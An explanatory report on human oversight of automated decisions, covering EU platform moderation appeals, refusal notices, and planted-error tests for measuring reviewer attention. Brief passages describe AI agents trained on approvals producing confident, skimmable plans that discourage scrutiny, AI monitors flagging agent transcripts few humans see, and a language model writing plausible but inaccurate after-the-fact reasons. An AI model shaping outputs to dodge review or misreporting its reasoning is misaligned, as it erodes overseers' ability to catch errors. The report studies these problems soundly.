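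Platforms reported more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a report by the Greek trade publication InfoCom on the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA). In August 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,714,634,412 statements of reasons for a 180-day period.

Users can complain to the platform and, if that fails, take the dispute to an independent body without going to court. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. That is a substantial benefit, and few of those users would have gone to court over a deleted post.

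More recent figures show a higher reversal rate. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up figures from the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

Still, people appeal only a small share of decisions. Those 63 million complaints equal about 0.7% of the nine billion decisions in the previous half-year, or 1.7% of the 3.7 billion in the later count. These percentages are rough because the complaints and decisions cover different periods. Many decisions also concern spam or advertisements, whose posters may already know why the platform removed them.

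The reversal rate is a poor measure of errors, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. People who appeal are probably more likely than others to have been wronged, and the platform reviews its own decisions. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's rate may be low because it makes fewer mistakes or because its reviewers uphold more of them. SHEIN may remove products carelessly, or it may restore listings once sellers send in a missing document.

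Very few people get an independent review. Users of very large platforms took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. The Commission reports that 52% of closed cases went against the platform in the first half of the year, but it counted only disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Both figures suggest that internal review leaves some bad decisions standing, but they don't show how many, because the few people who go this far may have unusually strong cases.

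### Do mass-produced reasons help anyone object?

The public counts don't show whether the statements of reasons helped, because a user can see that her video has disappeared and appeal without reading why. To measure the effect, a platform would have to give some users a specific reason and others a generic one, then compare how many wrong decisions each group got reversed.

A statement can help if it identifies the passage, the rule and why the passage breaks the rule. Suppose a platform removes a historian's post because it quotes a racist slogan. "Your post violates our policy on hateful content" gives her the rule, but she has to guess which sentence led to the removal. If the notice quotes the slogan and adds that the software detected no criticism or historical discussion, she can point to where she discusses the slogan in the next paragraph.

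Users need to know which rule a moderation decision applied because, according to the Commission, 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law on illegal content. Those terms aren't in a statute book, so the notice should link to the exact rule.

When the same few sentences cover millions of different decisions, the statements can be too vague to help the users who receive them. The volume of decisions doesn't by itself make this necessary, because software can write a specific reason for each of a billion posts. Even vague statements can help researchers, who can use the public database to see how often a platform uses a particular rule.

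A clear reason is also of little use if the user can't respond to it. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Under such a system, the historian could tell Meta that she disagreed but couldn't explain why.

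The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Meta must make its tool for reporting illegal content accessible within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20. This helps people who report posts, but a user whose own post Meta has removed will benefit more from a chance to explain herself.

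### Feeling fairly treated

Whether appeals correct mistakes and whether people find decisions fair are separate questions. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, compared several designs for appealing against content moderation in an online experiment. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none increased people's sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A form for correcting facts would not let people raise most of these objections.

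*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports more encouraging results from a loan scenario. The researchers asked 267 people to judge decisions with or without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations improved people's view of how fairly the lender had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either. Participants' comments also showed a conflict between wanting to understand the decision and having too much to read.

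The two experiments differ in subject and design, so they don't settle how much an appeal improves people's sense of fairness. Both also measured perceptions, so a pleasant procedure could score well without correcting any wrong refusals. Kizilcec's study shows that an explanation can restore disappointed students' trust without anyone checking their grades.

### How many refusals could appeals correct?

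If 10% of the lender's 74 wrongly refused applicants appeal successfully, about seven refusals are reversed, compared with about 30 if 40% appeal successfully. Both rates are invented, as are the rates for each step in this table.

| | Harder process | Easier process |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who notice the mistake | 50% | 75% |
| Those who then appeal | 40% | 67% |
| Appeals from them that the reviewer grants | 50% | 80% |
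| Wrong refusals that appeals correct | 10% | 40% |

The rates at each step multiply, so a modest gain in each quadruples the overall rate. A single bad step also limits the overall rate. If the reviewer grants only half of the justified appeals, the overall rate can't exceed 50%, even with a perfect notice.

Applicants whom the lender refused correctly will appeal too. If 5% of the 9,800 do so, they will send 490 appeals, compared with 37 from wrongly refused applicants in the easier process. Only 7% of the appeals would concern a mistake, though that is still a far higher rate than the one in 161 among the files that nobody opened.

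At five minutes each, 527 appeals would take 44 of the lender's 200 hours and correct about 30 refusals. Officers correct 126 refusals in 200 hours of reading alerts, so an hour spent on appeals would correct about as many as an hour spent on alerts. If each appeal took 20 minutes, appeals would take 176 hours and leave only 24 for everything else. Showing the disputed figure beside the new payslip therefore helps the officers as well as the applicant.

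Platforms have a similar problem with groundless complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, almost all at YouTube. Such penalties can protect reviewers' time, but they may discourage people with good cases. The lender could instead ask for a document that supports the correction, which is little trouble for an applicant who was wrongly refused and gives others less reason to try.

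### When a short reason hides the real one

A short notice allows the lender to mislead applicants. Suppose its system also lowers the scores of people in certain postcodes, and an applicant fails on both her score and the debt limit. The lender could cite only the debt limit, which sounds reasonable, and omit the postcode. Even if it didn't mean to deceive her, it might prefer the reason that attracts the fewest appeals.

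Few applicants would notice one postcode adjustment among forty factors, so the exhaustive notice doesn't solve this. A better safeguard is to send the short notice and provide the full record on request. The record should include all the data the system used, each rule it applied and the result, and anything an officer did. An applicant may not understand all of it, but she can take it to an adviser, a consumer organization or a regulator.

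The lender might object that the record would expose trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company with this concern must give the protected information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Access on request still has limits. Most applicants will never ask, and only an auditor can find out whether the system treats one neighbourhood worse than others. The lender also has to save the record at the time of the decision, because if a language model writes the reasons months later, they may be plausible without matching how the system made the decision.

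The lender can test a short reason by correcting the disputed figure and running the application again. If the woman's income changes from 2,100 to 3,100 and the system approves her loan, the notice gave the decisive reason. If the system still refuses her, the notice omitted a reason, and the lender should send it to her and let her contest it too, with a new deadline.

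## How to test whether an interface informs or overloads

The lender can rerun an application to check whether the refusal letter gave the decisive reason. But to find out whether applicants notice a wrong figure in the letter, or whether officers notice one in the file, the lender has to observe people working on cases whose right answer it already knows.

### Figures that look good while errors pass

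Most organizations can easily count approvals, but accurate and random review can produce the same approval rate. Of the 336 refusals that the stricter rule flags each month, 196 are correct and 140 are wrong, so officers who made no mistakes would approve 58% of the flagged refusals. Officers who reversed 140 at random would have the same approval rate, but they would correct only about 58 of the wrong refusals and overturn about 82 correct ones.

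A change in the approval rate is also ambiguous. If officers confirm 70% of flagged refusals this year and 80% next year, the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that inattention could reinforce itself, because developers often train and evaluate AI agents on users' reactions. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Later versions produce more plans that are confident and easy to skim, which users examine even less. The paper has no data showing that this has happened.

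Satisfaction and stated trust have a similar weakness, as the study of cognitive forcing showed, because people can like and trust an interface that hides mistakes.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong outputs that people reject ÷ all wrong outputs |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Correct outputs that people reject ÷ all correct outputs |
| Confidence gap | Average stated chance of being right − share of judgements that are right |
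| Time and complexity | Extra minutes spent for each extra document in a file |
| Self-reported load | Score on the NASA Task Load Index |
| Comprehension of a notice | Questions about it that people answer correctly ÷ questions asked |
| Successful correction | Wrong decisions that affected people get reversed ÷ all wrong decisions |

The first two measures belong together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. Suppose a new screen full of red warnings raises the share of wrong refusals that officers catch from 70% to 90%, but also raises the share of correct refusals they overturn from 10% to 30%. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell wrong cases from correct ones:

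d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.1) is −1.28, z(0.3) is −0.52, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The old screen gives 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80, and the new one gives 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80, so the officers have become more suspicious without getting better at recognizing mistakes. The lender might still prefer the new screen, because on 336 alerts the officers would correct 126 wrong refusals instead of 98. But they would also approve about 39 more loans that should be refused.

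To measure the confidence gap, the lender asks the officer how likely she is to be right about each file. If her answers average 85% and she is right about 75% of the files, she is overconfident by ten points. The lender should compute the gap for each type of case, because an average can hide overconfidence. An officer who says 80% every time has no overall gap if she is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of an equal number of self-employed ones, but she is overconfident by 15 points about the self-employed. The lender should also separately check how confident she was on files where she missed an error, because in tests of agents' traces, confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

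Complicated files should take longer to review. If an officer spends 10 minutes on a file with two documents and 26 minutes on one with ten, each extra document takes her two minutes. If she later spends only 11 minutes on files with ten documents, she may be skimming, or she may have learned which document to open first. Counting the errors she catches helps to distinguish between these explanations.

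The NASA Task Load Index, published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988, asks people to rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times they choose it:

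load = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose an officer gives these ratings, with weights in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), time pressure 75 (4), effort 70 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 60 (1) and physical demand 5 (0). Her weighted load is 1,050 / 15, or 70. A simple average would be 55, because it gives physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, the same weight as the other ratings.

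An officer who has stopped reading may report a low load, much as the hospital worker who had given up on alerts reported no fatigue. A low score is a good sign only if she also catches errors. If she misses errors and reports a high load, shorter or clearer material may help. If she misses them and reports a low load, the lender should find out whether she is looking at the files.

The lender could test its exhaustive and short refusal notices for applicants by giving volunteers an invented applicant's payslips and one of the two notices, chosen at random. It would ask them what income the system used, whether a person reviewed the application and how to challenge the refusal. It would then count how many volunteers find the wrong income and correct it through the real form. Some should receive a notice without a mistake, so that the lender can see how often each version prompts groundless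 corrections. About 90 people per notice would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 50% one.

The success rate has to include everyone who received a wrong decision. If the lender counted only people who appealed, a notice that almost nobody understood could score well because the few who appealed succeeded.

### Planting errors with a known answer

A planted-error test adds known mistakes to people's work and counts how many they catch. Anthropic's swapped commands were a test of this kind, with one planted error per tester. The lender could run its own test in six steps:

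1. Collect real wrong refusals from appeals and random samples, and note what kinds of mistakes they contain.
2. Copy some approved applications and introduce the same kinds of mistakes. For example, replace an applicant's income with an outdated figure so that the system refuses the loan, but leave the payslips unchanged.
3. Ask experienced officers who won't take part in the test whether each file contains enough information to reveal the mistake. Discard the files that don't.
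4. Assign the files to the old and new interfaces at random, and have every officer use both.
5. Mix the planted errors with ordinary files at random times. Include refusals that the experienced officers have confirmed as correct.
6. Record each decision, how long it took and how confident the officer was. Remove the planted files before any letters go out.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a similar test with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They then saw an AI system's scores, rated how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They excluded eight of these from the analysis because the right score was unclear or participants couldn't have found the error from the video alone.

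For a randomly chosen planted error and correct AI score, there was a 77% chance that participants had agreed less with the planted error, compared with 50% for guessing. But the conditions helped participants, because more than a quarter of the scores contained planted errors and the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. Dong and colleagues also checked whether participants moved their own scores toward the planted ones. The lender needs a similar check, because an officer may doubt a refusal and still let it stand.

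The kinds of errors planted affect the result. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may find different errors hard, but a lender that planted only wrong figures couldn't learn whether officers notice a missing bank statement. Litvak also didn't count false positives, so the results don't show whether the systems that caught the most errors also flagged the most correct material.

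At large AI companies, other software often determines what a person sees in the interface. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's reports that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. If the company chose those 50 at random, a planted flaw that a monitor had flagged would still have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The company would need to record the stage at which each planted flaw got through, because a better interface can't help reviewers catch flaws that never reach them.

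### How many planted errors are enough

If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but luck has a large effect on such a small test. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

[p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval is (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 39% to 78%. If officers catch 15 of 20 with another interface, its interval is about 53% to 89%, so the two interfaces could easily be equally good.

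The lender would need about 350 independent judgements per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 judgements per interface. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit in a comparison of AI systems. The two best systems caught 76.7% and 81.1% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers, and the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of about nine points was significant with 177 errors in astrophysics papers.

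Judgements by the same officer aren't independent, because a careful officer tends to do well on all of her files. If five officers each see 20 planted errors, the number of independent judgements is roughly:

100 / [1 + (20 − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.1, the 100 judgements provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. Adding officers therefore helps more than giving the same five officers more files.

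At 36 minutes a file, checking 700 files with planted errors would take 420 hours, more than two months of the lender's entire checking time. If the lender added ten of these files a month to the normal queue, the test would take nearly six years. The lender can realistically look only for large differences between interfaces.

Planted errors can also improve the estimate from the random sample of unreviewed refusals. Suppose officers find 13 wrong refusals in a year's sample of 3,600 files and catch 60% of the errors planted in it. The sample then probably contained about 22 wrong refusals (13 / 0.6). If the 60% comes from only 20 planted errors, the estimate could range from about 17 to 33, even before accounting for chance variation in the 13 found. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

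### Realism and reviewers who expect a test

Airports have long used planted-error tests. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-threat score. But screeners found a smaller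 share of the items in covert tests (79%) than of the planted threats. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

Planted items can also be recognizable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of planted threats had a visual flaw or appeared in an unrealistic place. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much such cues help screeners. They estimated that removing the one kind of flaw that made threats easier to find would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. At the lender, a planted error might be recognizable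 because the altered income is always a round number.

Reviewers may also recognize repeated items. The airport's average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The lender should therefore retire planted files after using them.

Officers who expect a test may read every file more carefully, which is good for applicants as long as the tests continue. But a short trial would overstate how carefully officers normally read. Immediate feedback is also risky, because a screener who learns that an alarm wasn't a planted threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

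The share of planted errors matters too, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. If half the files in a lender's trial were wrong, officers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than in a random sample of unreviewed refusals, where fewer than one file in 100 is wrong.

### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

A one-day test can't reveal damage that builds up over months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires, as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators. Among other evidence, they cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

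Much of this evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people whose job was to check the AI's work. It makes the claim plausible, but doesn't show that someone catches fewer of an agent's errors after six months of approving its work. Repeated planted-error tests could show whether this happens, if the lender kept the difficulty constant and compared the officers with colleagues who still assessed applications themselves.

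Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge results, while people using an agent have to authorize its actions as a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. These are reasons adapting might be harder, but only tests over time can show whether people manage it.

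Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a better screen can't fix a session that is too long or a job that is beyond the overseer's skills. They also reject the view that better training will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated an AI that reliable. Training that relies on approvals from worn-out users may even reward outputs that discourage scrutiny.

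The paper proposes several signs that attention is declining. Each has a possible innocent explanation:

| Sign | What the lender might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Officers spend no longer on complicated files than on simple ones | They have become more skilled |
| Overrides | Officers disagree with the system less often | The system has improved |
| Requests for evidence | Officers open no more documents for a mortgage than for an overdraft | The first screen already shows the evidence |
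| Style and fatigue | Explanations become longer or more confident as officers tire | Harder cases arrive later in the day |
| Missed planted errors | Officers catch fewer than before | The latest planted errors were harder |

The signs based on requests for evidence and on style are new proposals by Mitchell and colleagues. The other three draw on earlier research, and planted errors have the best support, from the airport data. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that any of these signs works for people overseeing AI agents.

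Mitchell and colleagues also admit that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. Once people know that a measure counts, they can change it without improving their work. For example, an officer can leave a file open while she makes coffee, or click on a payslip without reading it.

Small samples are another reason not to judge individuals this way. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 took 93 planted threats per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, and that took 159. They also confirmed that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

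new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If 93 threats give a reliability of r = 0.7, 20 threats give only about 0.33. With ten planted errors a month shared among five officers, each officer would see 24 a year, too few to score one officer reliably. The lender should therefore use the results to judge the interface and working conditions, not to discipline an officer.

### Remedies away from the screen

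The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend include changes to working conditions, such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI, and shifts that share long or high-stakes tasks among several people. If an overseer misses planted errors, that could trigger a break or retraining.

Research on monitoring gives some support for breaks and rotation. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. In the flight simulation that Lee and See describe, taking back control improved later monitoring, which supports rotation. But neither result shows how long a loan officer should work before a break. EU rules limit airport X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security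 Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The lender could compare how many planted errors officers catch in the first and third hours of a shift.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to confirm refusals. The lender can change her bonus or have someone else do the checking. A programmer working alone with an agent can't separate the roles, because she wants the task finished and also has to stop the agent when necessary.

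### Estimating load from data the system already has

A fixed schedule of breaks doesn't account for sudden busy periods. For their proposed submarine display, Conklin and colleagues would estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records, without body sensors. Load is high if the submarine is tracking more than 15 contacts, such as nearby ships, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. Load is low or normal if it is tracking fewer than five contacts.

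In this design, the software would estimate exposure to cyberattack separately. During a routine communications window, outside connections are open and the technician has little else to do, so the software would show him more alerts. While the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connections, the software would hold back low-value alerts. Depending on the risk and the technician's capacity, it would handle an alert itself, ask him to check one step or the whole chain of reasoning, or send the alert to experts ashore.

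Nobody has validated this system. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say the rules still need calibration. Some rules conflict. If 16 contacts are all more than about three nautical miles away, one rule sets the load to high and another sets it to low or normal. They exclude some alert counts because an attacker might influence those counts, but elsewhere they list alert volume as an input. They also recognize that hiding more alerts during busy periods could teach the technician to approve whatever remains, so they propose requiring him to review some cases regularly, but they haven't tested this.

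Researchers could test the central claim by planting false classifications at random moments in simulated watches and checking whether technicians miss more of them when the estimated load is high. The lender could run the same test using the number of files waiting for each officer as the measure of load. If officers catch 80% of planted errors on quiet days and 60% on busy ones, the lender would need about 80 independent judgements from each kind of day to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Conklin and colleagues accept that their design is no better than sorting alerts by risk if the submarine's data add no predictive value beyond the AI model's own confidence.
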